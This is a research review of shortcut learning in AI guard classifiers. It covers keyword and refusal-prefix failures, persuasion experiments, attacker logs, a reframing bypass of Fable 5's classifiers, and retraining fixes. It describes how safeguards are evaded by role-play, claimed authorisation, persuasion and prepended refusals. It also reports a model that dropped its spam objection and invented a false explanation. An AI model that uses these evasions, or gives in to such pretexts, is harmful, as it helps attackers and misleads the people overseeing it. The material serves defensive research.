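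The harmful prompts in XSTest are evidence against a strong version of that claim. They contain even more safe-associated words than the harmless ones, so a guard that only counted words would miss nearly all of them, but WildGuard caught 91.5%. A prompt's vocabulary seems to influence WildGuard's verdict, especially by causing false alarms, but the guard clearly uses other information too.

### Subtracting the effect of keywords

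If a guard's score is partly a reaction to keywords, it should be possible to estimate that part and remove it. Tasawong and colleagues did this for WildGuard by shuffling the words of each prompt, which destroys the sentence but keeps the vocabulary. They ran the guard on the shuffled version and subtracted a share of the result:

corrected score = f(X) − α · λ · f(shuffled X)

Here f is the guard's raw score, λ is larger for prompts with more of the associated keywords, and α sets the strength of the correction.

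Suppose the guard flags anything with a harm score above zero. A harmless prompt about killing a computer process scores 0.5, and its shuffled version scores 2.0. With λ = 0.4 and α = 1, the corrected score is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the guard no longer flags the prompt. But a harmful prompt with the same two scores would also be corrected to −0.3, and the guard would miss it.

At full strength, correcting for harm-associated words lowered average recall across the six test sets from 93.6% to 86.3% and raised precision from 69.2% to 75.0%. Correcting for safe-associated words raised recall to 95.0% and lowered precision to 65.1%.

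The correction for harm-associated words improved F1 by 1.2 points at best, from 79.6% to 80.8%. An operator may be able to get much the same effect more simply by raising the guard's threshold, which also trades recall for precision. A more basic problem is that many harm-associated words are real evidence of what a request is about. A request for a forged note still contains "forged" and "note" after its words are shuffled. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that the correction removes a shortcut without adding any understanding, and they recommend addressing shortcuts during training.

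### Trigger words and position in attack detectors

The training data for attack detectors is full of stock attack phrases. Li and colleagues tested five of these detectors on ordinary harmless prompts and on 113 harmless prompts that each contained three words common in attacks. They then removed those words and tested the 113 prompts again.

| Detector | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Prompts with trigger words flagged | Same prompts, words removed |
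|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns are the better test, because the first two compare different prompts. Removing the trigger words eliminated 30 of the 40 points by which ProtectAI's false-positive rate had risen, but only about 11 of 49 for Lakera Guard, so most of Lakera Guard's rise must come from something else in those prompts. The study's claim that one inserted word raises false alarms by 40 to 50 points is therefore too strong. Trigger words do raise the false-positive rate for most of these detectors, but the effect ranges from 1 to 30 points.

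Li and colleagues also found a shortcut based on a question's position in the prompt rather than its wording. They gave pairs of unrelated harmless questions to language models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. A version of Llama 3 with a defence called StruQ refused 6% of general-knowledge questions that came first in the prompt and 90% of those that came second. Without the defence, the model refused 4% of the second questions. In many attack examples the injected instruction comes late in the prompt, so position alone predicts the label. These models were not guards, but developers train both on similar labelled examples.

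### Refusals as a sign of safety

The clearest link between training data and errors is in guards that check answers. Developers often collect harmless answers from a safety-trained model, which tends to refuse harmful prompts, and harmful answers from a model without such training. Feng and colleagues examined the result in WildGuard's training data, where 10,651 of the 21,286 answers to harmful prompts are refusals, all labeled "unharmful". An answer can contain a refusal and still give the harmful content, but the training data has no such example labeled harmful.

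To test whether this matters, they added a refusal sentence to the start of 282 harmful answers from WildGuard's test set. They tried three refusals on each answer, and counted a failure if at least one changed a correct "harmful" verdict to "unharmful". As a control, they did the same with three sentences that were not refusals.

| Guard | Training data | Failures, refusal sentences | Failures, control sentences |
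|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis 2.0 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis 2.0 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard had caught 67.4% of the answers before the change, so the refusals removed more than half of its correct flags. Writing out their reasoning before giving a verdict did not protect the two GuardReasoner models. In their training data, 99.4% of refusals are labeled "unharmful".

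The two guards whose training data included Aegis 2.0 reacted to refusals about as much as to the control sentences. That dataset includes 5,200 harmless answers added in a wider range of styles, some of which offer an alternative or explain the danger. Refusals would still predict harmlessness, but a guard could also learn other signs of a harmless answer. There are only two such guards, both from NVIDIA, so other differences in training could also explain the result.

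The same dataset did not prevent every shortcut. NemoGuard also comes from the Aegis 2.0 project, but its recall fell 14 points when prompts contained words associated with safe prompts.

The refusal effect seems to depend more on meaning than on keywords. When Feng and colleagues split the refusals into parts, a bare fragment of a refusal changed about 5% of WildGuard's verdicts, the full sentence changed 21%, and the part that expressed no refusal changed none. WildGuard seems to respond to the sentence's meaning but misclassify the request because of it, so a classifier can respond to meaning and still rely on a shortcut.

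Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose developers have not published their training data, also showed the effect. In the three families with two sizes, the smaller guard's failure rate was on average 6 to 7 percentage points higher than the larger guard's.

Feng and colleagues also removed much of the effect without retraining. In seven guards, they switched off the internal components most involved in the shortcut, between 0.7% and 8.6% of those they examined. Average failures fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The guards still recognised genuine refusals almost as well as before, which suggests that the shortcut is partly separate from that ability. Recall on the unmodified answers rose from 71.6% to 76.7% while F1 hardly changed, so the guards probably also raised more false alarms.

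### Probes that count words

A probe is a small classifier that takes the protected model's internal state as input instead of the text. It needs very little extra computation, and if the protected model's internal state encodes what a request means, a probe might be able to use that information. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The probes were more than 98% accurate on test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts. But a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, scored between 84% and 100% on the same task, and usually above 95%.

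The probes failed on new datasets. Those trained to separate ForbiddenQuestions, a set of harmful questions, from the harmless instructions in Alpaca recognised at most 7.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, whereas random guessing would have caught half. A likely reason is that the probes learned to treat questions as harmful and instructions as harmless, and HarmBench consists mostly of instructions. This would be the reverse of the pattern in WildGuard's data, and equally useless for detecting harm.

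To test sentence form more directly, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length. The probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. GPT-4o then reworded the harmless requests from two of the datasets to change their form, and the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The rewording may also have removed some leftover alarming words, so the change in form might not explain all of the improvement.

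Words alone also caused many errors. On XSTest's harmless prompts, the probes had false-positive rates of 40% to 80%, whereas Karne found rates of 0% to 4% for guard models without extra training. Each probe was trained on only one harmful and one harmless dataset, while developers train guard models on much more varied data. The probe results show how strong a shortcut can become, but they are a poor estimate of its strength in a typical guard.

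*The Illusion of Intent* calls such probes "sophisticated keyword counters". Removing the most predictive words from the prompts lowered AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. That is far worse than guessing, so the remaining text must have contained cues that misled the probes. This is strong evidence that the probes rely on surface features, though removing words also makes the text unnatural. The probes also did poorly on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that share a vocabulary but differ in intent.

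*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes which check text as it streams often flag harmless biology prompts because they contain sensitive technical terms. Professionals are likely to notice these errors first. The paper's proposed method requires evidence from several parts of the text before it signals harm.

### Shifting a guard's internal state

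Adding or removing words changes what a text means, so Karne left the text alone and changed the internal state of Qwen3Guard instead. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. Karne used half of the reworded requests to calculate the explicitness direction, which is the average difference between the activations for the blunt and indirect versions of a request.

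From the other half, the test used the indirect requests that the protected model had answered. Karne added the explicitness direction to every token's activations at eight of the guard's layers. A strength of 1 is the average distance between an indirect request and its blunt version. The table shows the share of requests flagged, along with three controls.

| Direction added | None | Strength 0.2 | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 |
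|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitness | 26% | 57% | 91% | 100% |
| Explicitness, harm component removed | 26% | 40% | 57% | 85% |
| Explicitness, from harmless requests | 26% | 47% | 70% | 96% |
| Random | 26% | 28% | 28% | 26% |

The random direction shows that not every disturbance of the same size makes the guard start flagging requests. The harm component is the part of the explicitness direction that overlaps with the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts. With that component removed, about half of the effect remained at the two lower strengths, and more at full strength, so the explicitness direction did more than add a harm signal. Karne calculated the third control only from harmless prompts, in indirect and blunt wording, yet it raised the flag rate almost as much.

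Karne says the result is consistent with guards treating explicitness as a sign of harm, but doesn't prove that they do. The test covers one guard and one kind of intervention. A model can also represent harm in several directions at once, so removing one may leave others in place.

Adding the same shift to every token at eight layers may also put the guard in a state that no real text would produce. And Karne shifted only harmful requests, so the test doesn't show whether the same shift would make the guard flag harmless ones. If it did, that would be the clearest sign that bluntness alone can decide a verdict.

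Measurements taken without any intervention support the same conclusion. Karne used the harm direction to measure how harmful a request appears inside the guard. For the 344 requests that softer wording unlocked, this measure was 2.1 standard deviations lower in Qwen3Guard for the softer version than for the blunt one, and it fell by a similar amount in Llama Guard 3. In the protected model it fell by 3.8 standard deviations, so probes on that model have the same weakness. The two main probes Karne trained let through 259 and 270 of the 344 requests.

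### Tone, purpose and length

Politeness does not seem to make guards in general more likely to classify text as safe. In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's tests of agent guards, polite and wordy instructions lowered the false-positive rate of the 4-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano by 4.8 points but raised that of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 by 3.0 points. The effect of politeness probably depends on each model's training data.

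Rewording a request to persuade appears to have a larger effect. On outside test sets, Karne found that Qwen3Guard caught 68% of harmful prompts written in known adversarial styles but only 8% of those reworded with persuasion techniques. The comparison is loose because the two groups contain different requests, but it fits Karne's broader explanation, based on retraining experiments, that "a style that appears under one label only becomes a shortcut". Developers collect many harmful examples that resemble jailbreaks, while calm, reasoned requests may appear mostly among the harmless examples.

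Guards make errors when a text is very short or very long. Zaratiana and colleagues found that GLiGuard wrongly flagged fragments such as "Her email inbox.", which give it too little context to judge. In long texts, guards miss harmful passages because neutral text dilutes them.

Guards could fail on long texts even if longer texts were no safer than short ones in the training data, so this failure may not be a shortcut. Chen and colleagues point out that developers train guards almost entirely on short texts. They also compared six guards with the general models they were built from, and found that guard training had mostly strengthened existing attention patterns without creating new ones for finding a harmful passage. A training set with every word, tone and sentence form balanced across both labels could therefore still produce a guard that fails on a long document.

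## Evidence from deployed systems and real misuse

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers testing open guard models on prompts they chose. Framing matters in practice only if the guards on commercial products make similar errors and people who misuse AI use such framing. Security companies and AI developers have published some evidence on both points, though much of it concerns the models that guards protect, not the guards themselves.

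### Guardrails on three commercial platforms

*How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, compares the built-in guardrails of three large cloud platforms that host AI models. Palo Alto Networks sells its own products for protecting AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in finding fault with the built-in guardrails. Unit 42 didn't name the platforms or describe their classifiers, which may not be small models.

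Unit 42 finished testing before 10 March 2025, with every filter at its strictest level and the same underlying model on all three platforms. The 1,000 harmless prompts included general knowledge questions, maths problems, image prompts and code reviews. The team chose the 123 harmful prompts from a pool of 300 in JailbreakBench because they had already worked as jailbreaks. The table shows the input filters' results.

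| Platform | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked | Discrimination | Role-play among the misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 0.1% | 0.53 | 42 of 51 |
| 2 | 91% | 0.6% | 0.90 | 10 of 11 |
| 3 | 93% | 13.1% | 0.80 | 7 of 9 |

Platform 1 blocked 65 harmful prompts, which leaves 58 misses, but Unit 42's breakdown of the misses covers only 51.

Role-play accounts for 59 of the 71 misses in the breakdown. This doesn't prove that role-play was harder to catch than other prompts, because Unit 42 doesn't say how many of the 123 prompts used it. If about 101 did, Platform 1 missed role-play and other prompts at the same rate. At least 42 of the prompts must have used role-play, so Platform 2 missed at most 24% of the role-play prompts and Platform 3 at most 17%. Commercial guards can therefore catch most role-play jailbreaks from a public collection, although their developers may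 have trained them on that collection.

Unit 42 did not test harmless role-play, so its figures may overstate how well the platforms distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Platform 3 blocked 95 harmless maths questions and 25 harmless code reviews, which suggests that it flags many kinds of unusual text. All seven harmless prompts that the input filters of Platforms 1 and 2 blocked were code reviews. Unit 42 suspects that the filters rely on keywords or on whether text looks like code, but it could only observe their verdicts.

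Few of the missed prompts produced anything harmful. Five led to harmful answers on Platform 1, and none did on the other two platforms, because the model refused or gave a safe reply. Unit 42 also switched off the input filters to test the output filters alone. The model refused 109 of the 123 prompts, leaving 14 harmful answers. Platform 2's output filter stopped 13 of them, Platform 1's nine and Platform 3's eight. All six that got past Platform 3's filter came from prompts that gave the AI a role. Fourteen answers are too few to rank the filters, but they show that some output guards miss harmful text even when the model has written it out in full.

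### A bypass of Anthropic's classifiers

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, one of the most capable models then on sale, with guard classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers as smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, but doesn't give their size. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past the safeguards, and on 12 June the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for all users until 1 July.

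The bypass changed the stated purpose of the request. According to security researcher Katie Moussouris (quoted in Willison, 2026), Fable 5 refused to review some code for security problems, and the Amazon researchers then asked it to repair the code instead. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a similar description. Both tasks require finding the flaws, so a guard that blocks the first and allows the second is responding at least partly to how the user describes the work.

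It is less clear that allowing the repair was a mistake. Programmers ask for repairs every day, and Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. In one case, however, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and that the bypass only let through requests within that margin. The company had an obvious interest in calling the problem minor, though outsiders can check its comparison with other models.

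Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledges that the new classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, but doesn't say how many more. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether the classifier is better at recognising misuse or only stricter about code. The 99% figure applies to only one technique, and the classifier might do much worse on a variant, as guards did when Bassani and Sanchez reworded their story wrapper.

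### Prompt logs from attackers

Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, studied what actual attackers do, whereas the Amazon researchers were looking for weaknesses. It analysed prompt logs and other files from attackers' machines and published the results in August 2026. The files came from AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers had exposed them online by mistake.

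Talos calls the collection "a significant corpus" but doesn't say how many logs or attackers it includes. The report presents ten case studies and gives the number of recovered sessions for three (64, five and two). In another case Talos recovered no conversations, only the attacker's standing instructions to the AI and the resulting tools and data. The sample is missing attackers who protect their files and people who misuse AI for anything unrelated to computing.

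Talos found that attackers most often told the model they had permission, and it found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate tricks. Many said they owned the target system, and many described the work as a hacking contest or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report security flaws. These are plain persona and goal framings. One group also wrote its instructions in neutral terms, which made them less explicit, much as Karne's indirect versions do. Some attackers split a task into parts that each looked harmless, which needs no wrapper. Talos gives no counts for these methods, so its ranking depends on its analysts' reading of the logs.

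In one case, a single claim appears to have changed the model's answer. An operator was building a system to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses, and the model objected that the messages implied a relationship with the sender that recipients might not have. The operator then said the recipients were former users of the operator's website. The model dropped its objection and invented an explanation for file names that contradicted the claim. Because the project stayed the same throughout the conversation, this case is better evidence of the claim's effect than a log in which the claim comes first and the model never objects.

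Other cases fit less well with Talos's conclusion that guardrails "did not provide much protection". Some models refused to continue without written proof of authorisation. One attacker argued with a model for a long time, then gave up and switched to one without safety training. For the operator behind the 64 sessions, the AI refused to run one attack on a live website without written authorisation, but in other conversations it carried out password attacks after the operator claimed to own the site.

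Talos judged that at least one person in the sample was a legitimate researcher working within the rules of a real bug bounty, and it couldn't decide about several others. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that the models are in a difficult position because they also have to serve professional security testers. In a later post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful work of this kind differ in who is doing it and under what authorisation. A prompt can't prove either, so Anthropic plans to block the riskiest of these tasks until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.

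The Talos logs are mainly evidence about the models that guards are meant to protect. They record what the user wrote and what the model did, but not whether a separate guard checked the exchange. If an input guard was running when a model helped an attacker, the guard must have let the request through, but Talos doesn't say which products had one. A refusal is equally hard to interpret, since it could come from the model's own training or from a guard.

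Google reported in 2025 that attackers had used similar pretexts, posing as contest participants or security researchers to get information that its Gemini model would otherwise withhold. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Gemini, investigations of break-ins and the company's own research. According to Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks*, it describes actors linked to China and North Korea who used personas when looking for software flaws. Talos relies on attackers leaving their files exposed, whereas Google can observe its own service, so these framings are unlikely to be common only among careless attackers.

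### Persuasion experiments on protected models

An attacker who claims permission and then gets help might have got it without the claim, so testing whether the claim makes a difference requires an experiment. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and elsewhere, ran a large one on protected models in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated substances.

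The researchers tested seven principles of persuasion, including authority, flattery and shared identity. For each principle, they wrote a prompt that used it and a comparison prompt that made the same request without it, keeping length, tone and context similar. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of three models, six substances, seven principles and two prompt types, or 126,000 in all. An automatic judge graded each reply as no, partial or full compliance, and its grades agreed fairly well with those of two human raters (ρ ≈ 0.73).

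| Principle | Compliance without it | Compliance with it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment (an easier request first) | 47% | 83% |
| Liking (praise) | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity (a favour) | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity (time pressure) | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof (others do it) | 57% | 76% |
| Unity (shared identity) | 23% | 45% |
| All seven | 35.3% | 51.3% |

Compliance rose for every principle on every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. In an earlier study of 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, persuasion raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%. Meincke and colleagues attribute the smaller effect on the newer models partly to those models' ability to reason before answering and partly to the earlier study's easier request, which was to insult the user.

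The measured effect of authority depends on the comparison prompt. In the published example, both prompts describe a fictional scene, and only the person asking changes, from a stranger to a famous scientist. The 10-point rise in compliance is therefore the effect of status within a role-play. The comparison prompt for commitment was the bare question, with no scene, and models complied with it 47% of the time. They complied with the authority prompt 35% of the time, so adding the scene and the famous scientist to the plain question seems to have lowered compliance.

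Compliance with the comparison prompts also varied widely, from 19% to 57% for the same substances and models. That 38-point range is more than twice the average effect of persuasion. Meincke and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the principles, because the effects varied with the wording. They also chose substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes explained. Persuasion has more room to change the outcome with such requests than with ones that models almost never answer.

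Buskila (2026), in *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B*, found that claims of clinical authority raised a small medical model's share of unsafe answers from 29.0% to 43.7%.

Neither experiment tested a guard. Guards may share this weakness, though, since Karne found that Qwen3Guard missed most harmful prompts reworded with persuasion techniques.

### Why logs cannot give a miss rate

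Records of real misuse are good evidence of which framings people use, but they can't show how often guards miss harmful requests that use those framings, because missed requests are usually not recognised as misuse.

The way investigators collect cases can make framing look rarer or more common than it is. Suppose people send a service 1,000 plain harmful requests and 1,000 framed ones, and its guard flags 900 of the plain requests and 300 of the framed ones. Framed requests are half of the total, but they make up only 25% of the 1,200 flagged requests and 87.5% of the 800 missed ones. An analyst who studied only flagged requests would underestimate how common framing is, and one who studied only missed requests would overestimate it. Talos's sample is probably closer to a sample of missed requests, because an attacker who gets help builds up files and tools that can later leak, while one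 who is refused may leave and try elsewhere.

The companies that run these services could do better by having people review a random sample of the requests their guards passed. Harmful requests are rare, so the sample would have to be large. If one passed request in 10,000 were harmful, reviewers would have to read 100,000 to find about ten. The companies would also have to keep conversations long enough to examine them, which reduces users' privacy. Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of Fable 5 customers' data, partly to study jailbreaks, and says the change has lost it goodwill with customers.

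Even with complete logs, reviewers couldn't always tell whether a request was harmful. When someone claims to be a security tester, reviewers see the same text as the guard, and Talos's analysts sometimes couldn't tell a real tester from an impostor after reading entire conversations. Controlled tests avoid this problem because the researchers decide in advance which requests are harmful, but they can't show how often real users send each kind of request.

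## Training guards to ignore framing

If guards learn to rely on wording because their training data is lopsided, training them on better data might prevent this. Tasawong and colleagues recommended this approach after correcting an already trained guard helped little. Developers have since trained guards on data that varies in explicitness, persona, purpose, paraphrasing, or text format. Each method improved the scores its developers chose to measure, but they checked false positives less consistently, and few tested their guards on kinds of framing missing from the training data.

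### Retraining Qwen3Guard on reworded requests

Karne divided the 647 reworded requests into 450 for training and 197 for testing, so the guard never trained on a test request in any wording. Each retrained version started from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and was trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. Karne trained each version three times, averaged the results, and reset the threshold each time so the guard flagged 1% of ordinary messages.

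The main test used the 105 held-out requests that Gemma, the protected model, had answered when they were worded indirectly. The table also shows how often each version flagged indirectly worded harmless prompts and XSTest's harmless prompts, which contain alarming words. The last column gives recall on harmful prompts from an outside benchmark that use persuasion techniques, such as citing an authority or an expert.

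| Training data | Recall, answered indirect requests | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | XSTest prompts flagged | Recall, persuasive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 8% |
| Harmful originals, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 12% |
| Harmful originals, ordinary harmless prompts, safe look-alikes | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 0% |
| Harmful requests at three levels, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 58% |
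| Harmful and harmless requests at three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 36% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at three levels, safe look-alikes | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 4% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at three levels, harmless requests with harm words, distillation | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 23% |

Training the guard on the harmful requests in their original wording raised its recall from 24% to 42%, but also raised the share of XSTest prompts it flagged from 0.4% to 13.7%. The harmless training examples were ordinary chatbot messages without alarming words, so such words became a strong predictor of the harmful label.

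When Karne trained the guard on all three versions of each harmful request, recall rose to 98%. The trained guard caught all 88 held-out requests that softer wording had unlocked, whereas the untouched guard had let 78% of them through. But the trained guard also flagged 16.1% of harmless prompts in indirect wording, compared with 0.7% of the same prompts in their original wording. Karne concludes that the guard had learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm because it had seen such wording only in harmful examples.

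The guard may also have been reacting to signs that a language model wrote the text. A model wrote two thirds of the harmful versions, while the harmless examples were real users' messages. A model also wrote the indirect harmless prompts in the test. Waibl and colleagues suspected a similar effect in their benchmark.

In the next version, Karne addressed both possible causes by replacing the ordinary harmless prompts with 450 harmless requests, each rewritten at all three levels by the same method as the harmful ones. The guard then flagged only 1.1% of harmless indirect prompts, and recall was still 89%. Discrimination on indirect text was 0.23 (0.24 − 0.01) for the untouched guard, 0.82 (0.98 − 0.16) with rewrites of the harmful requests only, and 0.88 (0.89 − 0.01) with rewrites of both.

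Lowering the original guard's threshold would not have achieved this. Even when Karne set the threshold so that the guard flagged 10% of ordinary messages, it caught only 68% of the indirect requests that had been answered.

The gain is less impressive on the 24 sets of harmful prompts from outside benchmarks. At the 1% limit, average recall was 44% for the untouched guard and 55% for the guard trained on both kinds of rewrites. But at a 2% limit, the untouched guard reached 53% and flagged 1.6% of XSTest prompts, compared with 9.4% for the retrained guard. An operator whose users write prompts like those in these benchmarks could therefore get most of the benefit by adjusting the threshold.

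### Why safe look-alikes made the guard worse

Developers often try to reduce false alarms by adding hard negatives, which are safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, to the training data. Karne added 1,350 from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. Without the rewrites, this cut recall from 42% to 4%, and the guard caught none of the persuasive prompts.

OR-Bench prompts are labeled "safe", and most raise sensitive subjects in indirect language. Only 14 of the 647 original harmful requests are indirect, which implies about 10 in the training set. Karne repeated each harmful request six times to balance the labels, giving about 60 indirect harmful examples against as many as 1,350 indirect harmless ones. A guard that treated indirect wording as safe would be right on about 96% of these examples, so training rewards that shortcut.

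The rewrites protected recall on the main test, which was still 91% with the OR-Bench prompts added. But recall on persuasive prompts fell from 36% to 4%, and average recall on the outside sets fell back to 44%, the same as for the original guard. The held-out requests came from the same rewriting process as the training data, so a developer who tested only on them would have missed these drops. The OR-Bench prompts were meant to reduce over-flagging, but the share of XSTest prompts that the guard flagged fell only from 9.4% to 8.3%.

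### Harm words and persuasion

The final version made two changes to reduce false alarms on harm words. Karne added 450 harmless requests that contain such words, again at all three levels. The training loss for harmless examples also gained a distillation term, which penalises the guard for moving away from its original scores:

loss = −log p(correct label) + w · Σ s · log(s / t)

Here, s is the probability that the retrained guard gives a verdict, t is the probability that the untouched guard gives it, and the sum runs over the possible verdicts. The weight w was 1. Suppose the untouched guard gives a harmless prompt a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of being unsafe, and retraining changes this to 50% each. The penalty is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. It would be zero if the probabilities had not changed.

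Adding extra harmless requests and a distillation term to training reduced the share of XSTest prompts the guard flagged from 9.4% to 4.8%. With both changes, its recall on answered indirect requests was 88%. The extra harmless requests alone lowered the XSTest rate to 6.8%, and the distillation term accounted for the rest. Using 1,500 of these requests instead of 450 brought almost no further improvement. XSTest has only 250 prompts, so the full reduction is about 12 fewer false alarms.

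However, recall on persuasive prompts fell from 36% to 23%. The distillation term may have contributed by keeping the guard close to the original, which had caught only 8% of those prompts. Recall on known adversarial styles rose from 69% to 74%, so the loss was specific to persuasion. This trade might suit the operator of a programming assistant, whose users often ask how to "kill" a process, better than an operator more worried about persuasive requests.

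Harmless training data also has to include ordinary messages. When Karne's only harmless examples were requests with harm words, the guard gave 7% to 11% of ordinary messages a harm score near 1. Staying within the 1% limit then required a threshold of 0.9995, and recall on the answered indirect requests fell to 40%.

Llama Guard 3 showed the same pattern with larger side effects. Training on rewrites of the harmful requests raised its recall from 5% to 99%, but the guard then flagged 38% of harmless indirect prompts. Adding harmless rewrites to the training data cut that rate to 1.3%, with recall at 90%. The guard still flagged 30% of XSTest prompts, which the final method reduced to 13%.

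### Each style under both labels

The failures all occurred because certain wording appeared mostly under one label in the training data. Guards treated indirect wording as a sign of harm when only harmful examples used it, and as a sign of safety when nearly all the indirect examples were harmless. They treated harm words as a sign of harm because the harmless examples lacked them. Developers therefore need to include each style of writing under both labels, in similar enough numbers that the style doesn't predict the label.

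This rule helps only with styles that the developers know about. The persuasive prompts partly test unfamiliar framing, because Karne removed any outside prompt that closely matched the training text. But their framing wasn't entirely new, since the indirect rewrites could also use pretexts, hypotheticals and third parties. The two versions trained on rewrites under both labels, without OR-Bench, still missed 64% and 77% of the persuasive prompts. Karne didn't test harmless prompts that use the same persuasion techniques, so it isn't clear how well the guards can tell harmful persuasive prompts from harmless ones.

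### HaloGuard's personas, purposes and formats

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes a much larger attempt to include personas, purposes and formats in both harmful and harmless training prompts. Astroware AI released the guard in July 2026, in versions with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. Its developers divided their safety policy into 2,940 subcategories and used language models to generate prompts for each. The dataset has about 1.26 million prompts, 35% of them harmful.

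Each harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart that keeps the topic and much of the vocabulary but changes the purpose. For arson, this might be a question about how investigators determine the cause of a fire. The developers also used more than 60 patterns to give some prompts a persona, a claim of authority, an educational or research purpose, or a story. Separately, a program put some prompts in code blocks, tables or structured data, or encoded them.

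| Treatment | Records |
|---|---|
| No wrapper | 623,336 |
| Persona, purpose or similar framing | 74,419 |
| Changed format or encoding | 210,396 |
| Both | 25,558 |

About a third of the prompts with a persona, purpose or similar framing also have a changed format. The framing count includes flattery and requests split into parts, and the format count includes ciphers and altered spacing. The number of prompts that use just a persona or a document format is therefore unknown.

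The developers say they put harmless prompts in the same wrappers as harmful ones, so that neither a role-play nor a code block would reveal the label. They also generated innocent role-plays and authority claims that look like jailbreaks. But they don't report how many wrapped prompts were harmful and how many were harmless, and the final dataset doesn't record which wrapper each prompt has. If 90% of the role-plays were harmful, the guard could still learn to treat role-play as a sign of harm.

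The harmless counterparts could also create a shortcut. The developers gave them nine kinds of legitimate purpose, including journalistic, historical and clinical ones. If these purposes are much more common in harmless prompts, the guard could learn to treat a stated purpose as a sign of safety, which would make it more vulnerable to goal framing. Harmful prompts with false educational or research purposes work against this, but without separate counts it's impossible to say whether there are enough of them.

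### HaloGuard's results

*HaloGuard 1.0* compares the two versions with other guards on seven benchmarks. HaloGuard's training data drew on the public training portions of four of them: ToxicChat, WildGuard's dataset and two versions of Aegis. The table shows average F1 on all seven benchmarks, on those four, and on the other three.

| Guard | All seven | Four with related training data | Other three |
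|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 4B | 92.1% | 89.5% | 95.5% |
| HaloGuard 0.8B | 90.9% | 88.5% | 94.1% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 87.0% | 84.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 86.2% | 83.8% | 89.4% |
| WildGuard 7B | 85.8% | 82.5% | 90.2% |

Familiar training data doesn't explain the whole lead, because HaloGuard also leads on the other three benchmarks. But of those three, the smaller HaloGuard beats PolyGuard only on OpenAI's moderation set and ties it on the other two.

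The smaller HaloGuard flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones, so its discrimination is about 0.86. For the larger version, the corresponding rates are 4.7% and 7.7% in one set of results and 3.5% and 9.6% in another, so its discrimination is about 0.87 or 0.88. The comparison with other guards reports only F1, so it doesn't show whether HaloGuard's lead comes from fewer false alarms or fewer misses.

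The comparison also doesn't show how much the wrappers helped, because the guards differ in many other ways. The benchmarks don't separate familiar framings from unfamiliar ones, so they don't show how well a guard handles framings absent from its training. Many of WildGuard's test prompts probably use framings familiar to HaloGuard, since its developers drew on nearly 50,000 of WildGuard's training prompts.

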